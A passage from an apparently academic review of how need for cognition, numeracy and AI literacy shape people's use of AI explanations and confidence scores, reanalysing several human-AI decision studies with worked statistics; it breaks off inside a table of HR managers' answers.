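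Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. They found the main carbohydrate source 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with plain explanations. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, and accuracy on those questions can be estimated from these averages at about 72% with plain explanations and 67% with forcing. Forcing raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong, but that was only a quarter of the questions, and the loss of about 5 points on the others nearly cancelled the gain.

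The experiment had no condition in which people saw the advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether the explanations helped anyone, though it can show whether forcing changed how people used them.

### High and low scorers

Buçinca and colleagues included the need for cognition questionnaire to check whether forcing would widen the gap between users, an effect known as intervention-generated inequality. They split the participants at the median score. The table shows how each group chose the ingredient to replace.

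| | High scorers, plain | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, plain | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed the advice | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| AI wrong: found the right ingredient | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| AI wrong: chose another wrong ingredient | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| All questions: found the right ingredient | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The shares for wrong advice don't add up to exactly 1 because they are averages from a statistical model.

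With plain explanations, the high scorers followed wrong advice 27 percentage points more often than the low scorers. This difference is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If people who enjoy thinking check explanations more carefully, one would expect the opposite.

However, when the advice was wrong, the low scorers were no better at finding the right ingredient, and both groups found it less than 10% of the time. The low scorers followed wrong advice less because they more often chose a different wrong ingredient. They also followed the AI less when it was right. The averages imply that high scorers with plain explanations chose the AI's ingredient about 85% of the time when it was right and 77% when it was wrong, compared with about 57% and 50% for low scorers. Neither group was good at telling right advice from wrong.

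Some of the low scorers may have been answering carelessly. Someone who clicks through the questions will follow the AI less often, get more answers wrong, and perhaps not report enjoying hard thinking. The researchers removed 49 people who kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate, but less extreme cases could have remained. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the first half of the experiment, so people who had just struggled with the task may have rated their enjoyment of thinking lower than they would have beforehand.

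### Did forcing help high scorers more?

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing benefited people with a high need for cognition more. Their evidence was that forcing significantly reduced overreliance among high scorers (p = 0.004), but not among low scorers. As with any two separate tests, this does not show that the effects differ. The interaction is the difference between the two reductions:

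(0.77 − 0.57) − (0.50 − 0.37) = 0.20 − 0.13 = 0.07.

The paper doesn't give a standard error for this number, but it can be estimated from the published F values. When a test compares two averages, F is the square of the difference divided by its standard error. F was 8.80 for the high scorers and 2.45 for the low scorers, so the standard errors of the two reductions are

0.20 / √8.80 = 0.067 and 0.13 / √2.45 = 0.083.

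The groups contain different people, so the standard error of the interaction is

√(0.067² + 0.083²) = 0.107.

The difference of 0.07 is about two thirds of its standard error (p ≈ 0.5), with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.14 to 0.28. Forcing may therefore have reduced overreliance much more among high scorers, equally in both groups, or somewhat more among low scorers. In relative terms, it reduced overreliance by 26% in both groups.

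The other results are similar. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct ingredients by 21 points among high scorers and 17 among low scorers, a difference of about half its standard error. The complete swap is the strongest evidence for the paper's conclusion. The share of correct swaps rose from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to about 6% among low scorers. By the same calculation, the difference between these increases is about 1.4 standard errors (p ≈ 0.15), and it is based on very few correct answers.

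If the true difference in overreliance is 0.07, a study with this design would need about 3,600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The standard error would have to fall from 0.107 to 0.025, which takes about 18 times as many participants.

The groups differed most clearly in how much they liked the designs. On a five-point scale, high scorers rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.75 with plain explanations and 3.44 with forcing. Low scorers' ratings rose from 3.73 to 3.86. The difference between these changes, 0.44 points, is about two standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.05), but it is one of many outcomes and could be due to chance. High scorers also trusted the AI less with forcing, while low scorers' average trust did not change.

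People who enjoy thinking disliked being made to think, possibly because they wanted to decide for themselves when to think and found the button or the 30-second wait annoying. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that low scorers might accept stricter forcing, which could also help them more. This is worth testing, because forcing could in principle replace motivation that a user lacks. Low scorers would then gain more from it than high scorers, and the confidence interval for the meal experiment doesn't exclude that.

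### Later studies

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, tested need for cognition on a harder task. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, each with eleven features. The AI was right on five of the eight. Some participants had no AI, some saw its prediction, confidence and overall accuracy, and the rest saw all of that plus one of four types of explanation: similar past applications, feature weights, an if-then rule or counterfactuals. Everything appeared at once, without participants having to ask for an explanation.

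In the loan study, the researchers expected high scorers to make more accurate decisions when they had explanations, but the two groups were almost equally accurate (p = 0.78). For people who are right about 60% of the time, the result is compatible with high scorers being anywhere from 4 percentage points less accurate to 5 points more accurate. The groups also did not differ in how difficult they found the task, and using the full range of scores instead of a median split did not change the results. But in the meal experiment, high scorers got the whole swap right 44% of the time, compared with 23% for low scorers.

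The reported test compares the accuracy of people who scored high and low on need for cognition. It does not compare how much each group gained from explanations over the AI's prediction alone, so it does not show that explanations benefit both groups equally. Cau and Spano planned for 286 people, based on their calculation for comparing all six versions of the screen. They calculated that testing the trait's main effect on accuracy needed 187 people, but testing an interaction between the trait and the explanations would probably need far more.

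Participants who saw explanations also ranked what had influenced their decisions. Low and high scorers both ranked the application itself first, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy third. Cau and Spano had expected low scorers to rank the information about the AI above the explanation. The rankings give no sign that low scorers ignored the explanations, although people may not know or accurately report what influenced them.

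Cau and Spano suggest that need for cognition may matter less when a task is complex. Their participants had little experience with loans, and the explanations added numbers to an already crowded screen. On Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, reading the explanations may have taken too much effort even for people who like thinking. But the studies also recruited different people, since Cau and Spano used another website, Prolific, and kept only participants who passed five attention checks. If careless participants caused much of the difference between high and low scorers in the meal experiment, stricter checks would remove it.

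Research by others is just as mixed. Cau and Spano describe two studies by Millecamp and colleagues on music recommendations. In the 2019 study, explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident in the playlists they had created and those with a high need less confident. In the 2020 follow-up, the trait had no detectable effect on how people perceived the explanations. Neither result is about decision accuracy, and people can become more confident without choosing better music.

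Cau and Spano also report a finding from Gajos and Mamykina's *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022). When people making decisions about nutrition saw an explanation without a recommendation, those who scored high on need for cognition learned more about the task than low scorers. People who understand the task may later be able to catch the AI's mistakes. But people can use an explanation to make a good decision without learning from it, so measuring learning can't replace measuring the immediate benefit.

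According to Cau and Spano, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no evidence that the effect of explanations on overreliance depended on need for cognition when the mazes were hard. Their test is more relevant than the loan study because it compares how explanations affect different people. One suggested reason for finding no difference is that the mazes were so hard that even people who like thinking relied on the AI. However, explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes on average, so the mazes were not too hard for explanations to work.

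Cau and Spano list further studies, some with cognitive forcing and some without, in which need for cognition did not reliably predict accuracy, learning or reliance. The tasks included identifying the period of a painting and recommending exercise.

### Local and global explanations

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports a sign that explanations can have opposite effects on high and low scorers. The paper reanalyses data from 242 people in two experiments, the loan study and one in which people screened job applicants. It compares local explanations, which show how much each feature mattered in one case, with explanations based on rules or on the model's general behaviour.

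When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, low scorers followed it less often with local explanations than with general ones (11% vs. 28%), while high scorers followed it more often (24% vs. 17%). This time the researchers tested the interaction, and it was significant (p = 0.041). They suggest that local explanations give low scorers something concrete to check, while high scorers think more about the reasons and end up justifying the AI's mistake to themselves.

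The meal experiment also fits the idea that thoughtful people can talk themselves into following bad advice, since high scorers followed wrong advice more often. But the evidence is weak, because the analysis includes only 133 decisions and the result only just reaches significance. The paper also variously describes the trait as a median split, a continuous score, and a comparison of the two ends of the scale, and a result this close to the threshold could easily change depending on which was used.

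The size of the effect is uncertain too. The coefficients in the paper's table imply that low scorers followed the wrong advice 81% of the time with general explanations and 62% with local ones, while high scorers followed it 67% of the time with general explanations and 80% with local ones. These figures may apply only to the hiring task, but the paper does not give enough information to reconcile them with the much lower percentages in the text. In the loan task, the supposedly general explanation was an if-then rule generated for the individual application, so that task compared two formats of local explanation.

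### Must users work for the explanation?

Need for cognition might matter only when people have to ask for an explanation or work to use it. Everyone may at least glance at an explanation that is already on the screen, but perhaps only people with a high need for cognition will click a button to see one. This idea comes from the two music studies. The trait made a difference in the 2019 study, where users had to open the explanations themselves, but not in the 2020 study, where the explanations were always visible.

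The other studies can be sorted in the same way:

| Study | Did users have to ask or do extra work? | Outcome | Difference between high and low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millecamp and colleagues, 2019 | Yes | Confidence in playlist | Low scorers became more confident, high scorers less |
| Millecamp and colleagues, 2020 | No | Perception of explanations | None detected |
| Buçinca and colleagues | In the three forcing designs | Following wrong advice | Not established |
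| Gajos and Mamykina | Yes, the user had to work out the answer | Learning | High scorers learned more |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | No | Following wrong advice | None detected |
| Cau and Spano, loans | No | Accuracy and difficulty | None detected |
| Cau and Spano, job applicants | Yes | Accuracy and following wrong advice | None detected |

The last row challenges the proposal most directly. In *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cau and Spano, 2025), people screened job applicants and could request one of four types of explanation. High and low scorers did not differ significantly in accuracy or overreliance, even though they had to ask for the explanations.

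Cau and Spano treat the learning result as an exception because participants did not have to request the explanation. But the result fits the broader version of the proposal, since people with no recommendation to copy have to use the explanation to work out an answer. The amount of thinking a design requires may therefore matter more than whether people have to click a button to see the explanation.

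The table gives the proposal only weak support. Differences appeared in two of the four studies that required extra work and in none of the three that did not. But one difference was in confidence and the other in learning, and only the learning result favours high scorers. The studies also used different tasks and participants. Concluding that extra work matters because the trait had a significant effect in one study but not in another would repeat the mistake of comparing significance levels, this time between studies.

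A better test would randomly assign high and low scorers to a plain or a demanding design. One might think that it also needs a group that sees only the advice, in order to measure the benefit of the explanation, but this group cancels out. Let H and L be the accuracy of high and low scorers. The gap in benefit with a demanding design is

(H_demanding − H_advice) − (L_demanding − L_advice),

and with a plain design it is

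(H_plain − H_advice) − (L_plain − L_advice).

Subtracting one gap from the other gives

(H_demanding − H_plain) − (L_demanding − L_plain).

This is the interaction from the meal experiment. Buçinca and colleagues therefore already collected the right kind of data to test the proposal, even without an advice-only group. For accuracy in finding the main carbohydrate source across all questions, the difference is

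(0.68 − 0.66) − (0.44 − 0.45) = 0.03,

which is well within what chance could produce. Their experiment favours the proposal slightly but would also have been likely to produce this result if the proposal were false.

Under the cost-benefit account, such studies could disagree even if the proposal is partly true. A button adds a little effort and might put off only people who dislike thinking, while a long, difficult explanation might put off everyone. But researchers can then explain any null result by saying the task was too easy or too hard. To avoid this, they could randomise people to several levels of effort and predict in advance that the difference between people with high and low need for cognition will be largest at intermediate levels.

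Researchers could vary the effort by using partial explanations, which give users some of the information and leave them to work out the rest. De Jong and colleagues (2025) describe these as a form of cognitive forcing intended to reduce overreliance. Researchers could change how much is missing while keeping the advice the same. If the proposal is right, the gap between high and low scorers should grow as users have more to fill in, until the task becomes too demanding for both groups.

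### Curiosity and working memory

Need for cognition overlaps with curiosity, but a person can want to know something without enjoying the effort of finding out. In the study of job applicants, Cau and Spano also measured epistemic curiosity (the desire to gain knowledge) and a broader tendency to seek out new experiences. Both correlated moderately with need for cognition. None of the three traits was linked to a significant difference in accuracy or overreliance.

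People who scored higher on the broader curiosity questionnaire requested AI assistance less often. Both they and people with a high need for cognition were more confident, while people who requested assistance were less confident. Some people may therefore have clicked the button because they were curious about the AI's reasons, and others because they didn't know the answer. A designer who uses requests to identify motivated users could easily pick out the unsure ones instead.

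Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, could limit the benefit of explanations even for people willing to read them. To use the counterfactuals in the loan study, participants had to compare three altered applications with the original across eleven features. The designers highlighted the changed features, which reduces how much a person has to remember. Someone with poor working memory might still lose track of the comparison and go back to the AI's answer.

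Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Cau and Spano in their loan study measured working memory, so their data can't separate people who did not want to read an explanation from people who tried but could not follow it. Recording how long people look at each part of the screen would help tell these groups apart. Both may give the same answer, but a shorter text or a button would help them differently.

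## Numeracy and the reading of AI confidence scores

A confidence score takes seconds to read, so enjoying mental effort should matter less than it does for an explanation. But using the score well takes some skill with probabilities, so people who are willing to read it can still misread it. Someone who sees "87% confident" has to know what the 87% refers to, compare it with their own chance of being right, and use the comparison to make a choice.

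### What the number refers to

When a chatbot gives a confidence score such as 87%, it is often unclear what the percentage refers to. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some read a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

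A user can't tell from a score whether it is calibrated. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), three groups totaling 126 people used an AI whose confidence scores were too low, about right or too high. The groups' trust in the scores did not differ detectably (p = 0.50), although their gains in accuracy did (p ≈ 0.003).

### When to follow a 70% score

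Suppose an AI advises a loan officer to refuse two applicants whom the officer would have approved. The AI reports 70% confidence each time, and the score is calibrated.

One applicant has just opened a bakery, and his accounts are hard to interpret. The officer expects to be right on about 55% of cases like this. The other applicant is a nurse whose income was low last year because she was on parental leave. A letter in her file confirms that she is back on full pay, but the AI doesn't have this information. The officer expects to be right on about 90% of such cases.

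Let a be the AI's chance of being right and h the officer's. With only two options, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that it is the AI is

a(1 − h) / (a(1 − h) + (1 − a)h).

For the baker, this is 0.315 / (0.315 + 0.165), or 66%, so she should follow the advice. For the nurse, it is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or 21%, so she should overrule it. Neither needs the formula to decide, because the result is above 50% whenever a is larger than h. That rule holds even if the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, although the percentages change. The 70% is an average over all applicants who look alike to the AI, and it is probably too high for those with a letter like the nurse's.

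An officer who follows every score above a fixed threshold would treat the two applicants the same and get one of them wrong. It is also a mistake to choose the opposite answer because the score is low. If the AI is 60% confident and the officer knows nothing else about the case, the opposite answer has only a 40% chance of being right. At 50%, the AI's answer is no better than a coin toss. Yet *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which stating the AI's accuracy made people rely on it more, even when the stated accuracy was 50%.

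The cost of each kind of error can also change the right decision. If the bank loses €10,000 when a borrower defaults and €2,000 when it turns away a good customer, it should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 2,000 / 12,000, or 17%. If an AI recommends approval with 70% confidence, an officer who fully trusts the score should still refuse the loan, because the chance of default is 30%.

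### Measuring numeracy

Objective tests ask people to calculate. *Talking about risk in the context of genomic tests (TARGET)* reports how 65 clinicians answered three such questions:

| Question | Correct answer | Clinicians who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| A drug causes a reaction in 1% of people. How many of 1,000 will react? | 10 | 97% |
| A drug causes a reaction in 1 in 1,000 people. What percentage is that? | 0.1% | 83% |
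| The chance of an infection is 0.0005. How many of 10,000 people might get it? | 5 | 58% |

Even among professionals who discuss risks with patients, about four in ten could not turn a small probability into a number of people.

Self-rating questionnaires measure how good people think they are with numbers and how much they like to receive information as numbers. Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024), in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, used both self-ratings and tests of numerical skill, and cite research in which each separately predicted the quality of medical and financial decisions. Someone who calculates well but doubts their own ability may still avoid using an AI's confidence score.

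People may also not notice when they misread something. In *How do young women approaching screening age interpret the NHS cervical screening leaflet?*, readers had trouble interpreting the leaflet but were on average 84% confident in their answers. More numerate readers were more confident, and confidence correlated only moderately with accuracy (r = 0.44).

Research on risk communication links two errors especially to low numeracy. Denominator neglect means focusing on how many times something happens and giving too little weight to the total number of cases. This can lead to ratio bias, in which the same chance seems larger when it is expressed in larger numbers. An AI that is 87% accurate makes 13 mistakes in 100 cases or 130 in 1,000, and the second version may sound worse.

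Explaining what a number means can reduce the difficulty. Gleaves and Broniatowski cite a study by Hibbard and Peters in which less numerate people understood more and made better decisions when the presentation highlighted what the information meant. Neither that study nor the research on the two errors was about AI advice.

### Percentages and frequencies in skin cancer screening

Psychologists have long recommended frequencies, such as "87 out of 100", because many people reason better with them than with probabilities. Cao and colleagues tested this with an AI's confidence scores. Fifty people without medical training looked at 15 skin images, three of which showed cancer. For each image, they judged whether it showed cancer and stated their confidence, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on 12 of the images.

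Cao and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. One had no confidence score. Another showed the model's raw score, which averaged 88%, too high for an AI that was right 80% of the time. A third showed a calibrated score, which averaged 80%.

The last display presented the calibrated score as a frequency. For a score of 72%, according to the display, the AI would predict 72 out of 100 similar samples to be benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. The 51 comes from multiplying by the score again (72 × 0.72 = 51.8).

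People who use the scores should switch to the AI's answer more often when its confidence is higher. The researchers looked for this pattern in the 375 decisions where the person initially disagreed with the AI.

| Display | Disagreements | Link between the AI's confidence and switching | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 76 | None detected (p = 0.62) | 8 of 18 |
| Raw percentage | 91 | None detected (p = 0.97) | 12 of 24 |
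| Calibrated percentage | 105 | None detected (p = 0.80) | 14 of 23 |
| Calibrated frequency | 103 | More switching at higher confidence (p < 0.001) | 12 of 21 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that participants had difficulty with probabilities and that frequencies communicated the AI's confidence better. They tested each display separately instead of comparing the displays directly. The difference between displays is large enough that a direct test would probably confirm it if the decisions were independent, but they are not, because each display had only about 13 people, all looking at the same 15 images.

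The frequency display may also have worked partly because people misread it. It multiplies by the score twice, which exaggerates the differences between cases. A score of 60% becomes 36 benign samples, and a score of 98% becomes 96. Someone who ignores the denominator and compares 36 with 96 will see a much bigger difference than someone who compares 60% with 98%. Participants shown frequencies did not rate their understanding significantly higher than those shown percentages. Testing a plainer version, such as "the AI is right on 72 out of 100 cases like this", would show whether the frequency itself helps.

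No display detectably reduced overreliance. The published counts imply that, across all four displays, people who disagreed with the advice switched to it in 46 of 86 cases when it was wrong and 154 of 289 when it was right. Both rates are 53%, so participants did not distinguish good advice from bad in these cases.

Showing the AI's confidence as a frequency helped people judge their own answers in some cases. When a person and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, the person's confidence rose by 13 points on a 100-point scale with no score and by 10 with the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 with the frequency. When people disagreed with the AI and ended up right, those who saw frequencies became 1.4 points more confident, the same as those who saw no score, while those who saw calibrated percentages became 12.7 points less confident.

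Reading the score correctly would not always have led to the right answer. The AI called one of the cancers benign with a raw confidence of 94%. Before seeing this advice, 43 of the 50 participants had recognised it as cancer, with an average confidence of 63%. If they had compared 63% with 94% and gone with the higher number, they would have switched to the wrong answer. Participants called 439 of the 750 images cancer before they saw the advice, although only 150 were. They may have thought that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, in which case overruling a fairly confident "benign" could be reasonable even though it lowers accuracy.

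### Familiarity with statistics

Cao and colleagues asked participants to rate their familiarity with probability and statistics on a five-point scale. Each additional point multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 2.27 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.23). For someone who would otherwise switch in 53% of disagreements, one more point corresponds to switching in about 72%. Older participants also switched more often, while familiarity with AI and trust in AI made no detectable difference.

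The researchers suggest that people who know little about statistics have trouble interpreting the AI's confidence scores, so they ignore or misuse them. That could be true, but the regression estimates how often people switch, not whether they switch at the right times. It also includes people who saw no score, and it has no interaction term between familiarity with statistics and whether a score was shown. People who felt confident with statistics may simply have been more willing to follow a computer.

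This willingness to switch to the AI's answer would have helped them even if they never looked at the score. The AI was right in 77% of disagreements, so extra switches would correct more mistakes than they created. Testing whether familiarity changes the effect of the display would have required comparing familiar and unfamiliar people within groups of only 13. The researchers also measured nine possible predictors and dropped the weakest, so the result needs to be replicated in a study that predicts it in advance.

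### Showing the user's chance next to the AI's

The comparison in the loan example requires both the AI's chance of being right and the person's own, but a confidence score gives only the first. People's confidence in their own answers is often a poor guide to the second, so Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tried to estimate it for them. Their participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

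Each participant first judged 20 cases alone. The system fitted a set of if-then rules to those answers, and the participant could correct the rules. For each new case, the system found the ten most similar past cases, used the rules to predict how the participant would answer them, and checked those answers against the truth. Each past case counts less the more it differs from the new one. If d is the distance between them, its weight is

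w = 2 / (2 + d),

and it contributes w + (1 − w) × 0.5 if the predicted answer is right and (1 − w) × 0.5 if it is wrong. The estimate is the average over the ten cases. For example, if all ten are at a distance of 2, w is 0.5. A right answer then counts as 0.75 and a wrong one as 0.25, so a person who gets eight out of ten right has an estimated chance of 65%, not 80%. In a test with 30 people, the estimates correlated moderately with actual accuracy (r = 0.48).

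In the main experiment, 289 people judged 20 more cases. The AI was right on 70% of them. The results were:

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| Advice with the AI's confidence | 72.0% |
| Advice with the AI's and the user's estimated chances | 75.8% |
| Advice only after the user's own answer, if the user's chance was higher | 76.7% |
| Explanation without advice, if the user's chance was higher | 75.4% |

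Only the workflow that sometimes asked for the user's answer first was significantly better than the AI's confidence alone (p = 0.027). The other two workflows came close to significance (p = 0.078 for both).

The AI's scores were calibrated and averaged 60% on half of the cases and 80% on the other half. Someone with a 70% chance of being right on every case does best by answering alone when the score is 60% and following the AI when it is 80%, for an accuracy of 75% ((0.70 + 0.80) / 2). Always following the AI or always ignoring it gives 70%. In this simplified version of the task, reading the score perfectly therefore raises accuracy by at most five points, which limits how much numeracy could matter. The limit is higher for people who know which cases they are good at. On average, participants who saw only the AI's score did no better than people without AI.

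Few people compared the two numbers, even when the display showed both with a sentence naming the higher one. Of the 59 people who saw this display, 19 reported following whichever chance was higher, and 15 ignored both. Others used the numbers only when they disagreed with the AI or felt unsure. Fourteen people doubted that the system could estimate their ability, so some may have ignored the numbers because they distrusted them rather than because they couldn't read them.

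Ma and colleagues argue that people who are weak at mathematics struggle to interpret probabilities, and that systems should make the comparison for them and change the order of steps accordingly. But they didn't measure numeracy, and every participant had at least a bachelor's degree, so the experiment can't show whether this helps less numerate people more than others.

### Words and percentages in chatbots

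People can understand phrases such as "fairly confident" without arithmetic, but they disagree about what the phrases mean. Suppose a loan officer expects to be right 75% of the time. She should keep her own answer if she takes an AI's "fairly confident" to mean 65%, but switch to the AI's answer if she takes it to mean 85%. A percentage removes this ambiguity only for people who know how to use it.

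Warren and colleagues compared confidence labels with percentages in an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or a drug dose. Depending on the group, the answer came with a label (high or low confidence), a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, source icons with a verbal statement of confidence, or nothing extra.

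People trusted the chatbot slightly more with a label than with a percentage, by 0.13 standard deviations. Across all the displays that showed confidence, people rated high-confidence answers as only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones, at 3.77 versus 3.62 on a five-point scale. The type of display did not detectably change this effect. A rise from 30% to 85% should make a large difference to anyone who reads the number as a probability of being right, so most participants either gave it little weight or did not read it that way.

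However, the experiment paired high and low confidence with both correct and incorrect answers, so the confidence shown did not indicate which answers were right. Participants also rated the chatbot without making a decision. The results therefore don't show whether words or numbers help people decide, and the paper reports no differences by numeracy. Most of the eight interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, though some found them vague without an explanation of how the system calculated them.

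Other recent evidence is also about averages. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were a little more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low (about 5.9 versus 5.6 on a seven-point scale). *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three papers on how AI systems communicate certainty, averaging 151 participants. One varied the wording and another varied the number, so neither could compare words with numbers for the same users.

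### Numeracy and AI confidence scores have not been tested together

No published experiment appears to have measured people's numeracy, randomly shown some of them an AI's confidence score, and tested whether numeracy changed the score's effect. In the closest study, by Gleaves and Broniatowski, 205 online workers used a tool for detecting coordinated misinformation campaigns.

The tool reports numbers, but they are not confidence scores. For example, it may report that 52.37% of an article's shares came from the most active 10% of accounts. Some participants saw only figures like this, while others were also told what they meant, such as that the percentage was suspiciously high. The second group was better at identifying links that might belong to a campaign. People with better mathematical ability and more confidence in it found the tool easier to interpret.

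Gleaves and Broniatowski conclude that explaining the meaning helps users regardless of individual differences. But the test they describe was whether the explanation improved judgements after accounting for numeracy. Less numerate people could still have gained far more, or far less, than others.

Broader studies of algorithmic advice don't fill the gap. Cao and colleagues cite Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), who found that people often give more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* reports a similar preference among 514 people who guessed the size of crowds in photos. The researchers controlled for numeracy but didn't test whether more numerate people responded differently to the algorithm. Numeracy also isn't clearly linked to a liking for AI. In *Differing perspectives on artificial intelligence in mental healthcare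 among patients*, 29% of patients with higher self-rated numeracy and 30% of those with lower numeracy were at least somewhat comfortable with an AI telling them that they were depressed.

The claim that numerate people gain more from confidence scores is an inference. Less numerate people make more mistakes with medical risks, and a confidence score is also a probability. But a confidence score of 87% is easier to read than a medical risk of 0.0005. People also have to compare the score with their own chance of being right, and numeracy may not help them estimate that. Numerate people could even gain less if they trust a precise number that is badly calibrated.

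An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by giving everyone an objective numeracy test, then randomly assigning them to see the AI's advice alone, with a calibrated confidence percentage, or with the percentage and a sentence comparing it with their own estimated chance of being right. If less numerate people mainly struggle to read and compare the percentage, the sentence should help them more than it helps others. If the main problem is that people don't believe the estimate of their own ability, the sentence should do little for either group.

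Individual accuracy in the study by Ma and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 10 points, the same as in the loan experiment used earlier to calculate sample sizes. If numerate people gained five points more from seeing the confidence percentage than less numerate people did, detecting that difference would take about 500 participants in total across two conditions, advice with the percentage and advice alone.

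## AI literacy and the reading of model explanations

Someone who is good with numbers can still misunderstand feature weights without some AI literacy, because they have to know what the weights describe. In the loan example, the officer's chart has three bars: 0.34 towards refusal for debt, 0.21 towards refusal for late payments and 0.15 towards approval for long employment.

Suppose the bank computed these weights with SHAP, a common method that compares each case with the average. SHAP weights add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. If the model's refusal score averages 0.38 and the bank refuses anyone above 0.5, her score is

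0.38 + 0.34 + 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.78.

Suppose also that the model simply multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. The weight of an input is then its fixed number times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If the number for debt is 0.85, the average applicant owes 30% of a year's income and this applicant owes 70%, the weight is

0.85 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.34.

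### Two misreadings of one chart

A loan officer who sees a weight of 0.34 on debt in a model's explanation may read it as a fact about borrowers and tell the applicant that her debt adds 34 percentage points to her risk of default. But the weight shows only how debt moved the model's score. Perhaps many past borrowers with large debts also had insecure jobs, and losing those jobs caused the defaults. Paying off debt would then lower this applicant's score without changing her real risk.

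The officer may also wrongly conclude that debt is the main reason whenever the system recommends refusal. The weight applies only to this applicant. If the next applicant owes 20% of a year's income, the weight for debt is 0.85 × (0.20 − 0.30) = −0.085, which slightly favours approval. In a more complex model, the effect of debt could also depend on the applicant's age or type of job, so no single number would describe it.

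Studies have found mistakes similar to both of these. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites studies in which users often misinterpreted the size of the weights, confused explanations of one case with explanations of the whole model, or generalised too far from complicated charts.

A neat chart can also explain a wrong answer. Suppose the bank's income figure is out of date and the applicant really owes 35% of a year's income. The weight for debt should then be about 0.04 and her score 0.48, so the bank should approve the loan. The chart based on the old figure looks just as neat, because SHAP explains whatever output the model produces. An officer who understands this will know to check the inputs, but she needs to know about lending to spot which one looks wrong.

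### Knowledge, self-ratings and frequency of use

Researchers measure AI literacy in different ways, and the results are not interchangeable. The most common method is a self-rating questionnaire. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) used 15 statements from a longer scale. Each begins with "I can" and describes an ability, such as explaining how machine learning works at a general level or naming weaknesses of AI.

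People answered the 15 statements very consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to related questions agree, was about 0.9 for each of the questionnaire's three parts. But alpha does not show whether people can do what they claim, because someone who overrates themselves on every statement also answers consistently.

A knowledge test avoids this problem. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) used one to select two very different groups. People in the AI group had to score at least four out of five on questions about computing and AI, while people in the other group had to report no knowledge of programming or AI and no AI classes. This makes the contrast clear but leaves out everyone in between, including most people who use AI at work.

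Other studies record how often people say they use AI, but a person can talk to a chatbot every day without ever having seen a feature weight. These reports can also be hard to interpret. In the study by Truss and colleagues, 59.4% of participants recruited online reported using tools for explaining AI models at least weekly. That is surprisingly high for tools that mainly developers use, so some participants may have counted any chatbot that gives reasons.

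### HR managers and a ranked list of applicants

Kalff and Simbeck studied 410 human-resources managers in Germany. They recreated part of a commercial recruiting dashboard that ranks job applicants. In the original dashboard, the top applicant had an A grade but matched the required skills much less well than lower-ranked applicants, and nothing on the screen explained why.

Everyone first saw the dashboard without an explanation. Kalff and Simbeck then randomly assigned each manager to see it with one of three explanations:

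- **Important features** listed what had influenced the ranking, without showing how strongly.
- **Counterfactuals** showed what would have to change for the AI to give a different result.
- **Ranking criteria** described in general terms what the model looks for.

For both versions, managers rated how trustworthy, understandable and useful the dashboard seemed. They also answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five factual statements about it, such as that the person in second place had more suitable skills. Random guessing would give an average of 1.67 correct answers.

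Kalff and Simbeck divided the managers into three groups by self-rated AI literacy. Explanations significantly improved the ratings of managers with medium and high literacy but not those of the 91 with low literacy. The low group's ratings still rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 in the high group. This gap of about 0.1 points is weak evidence that more literate managers felt they gained more, because one group was small and the researchers did not test the difference directly.

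The average number of correct answers, before and after the explanation, shows larger differences:

| Self-rated AI literacy | Important features | Counterfactuals | Ranking criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.73 → 2.17 |
| Medium | 2.75 → 2.95 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.68 → 2.20 |
| High | 1.98 → 3.35 | 2.29 → 2.55 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

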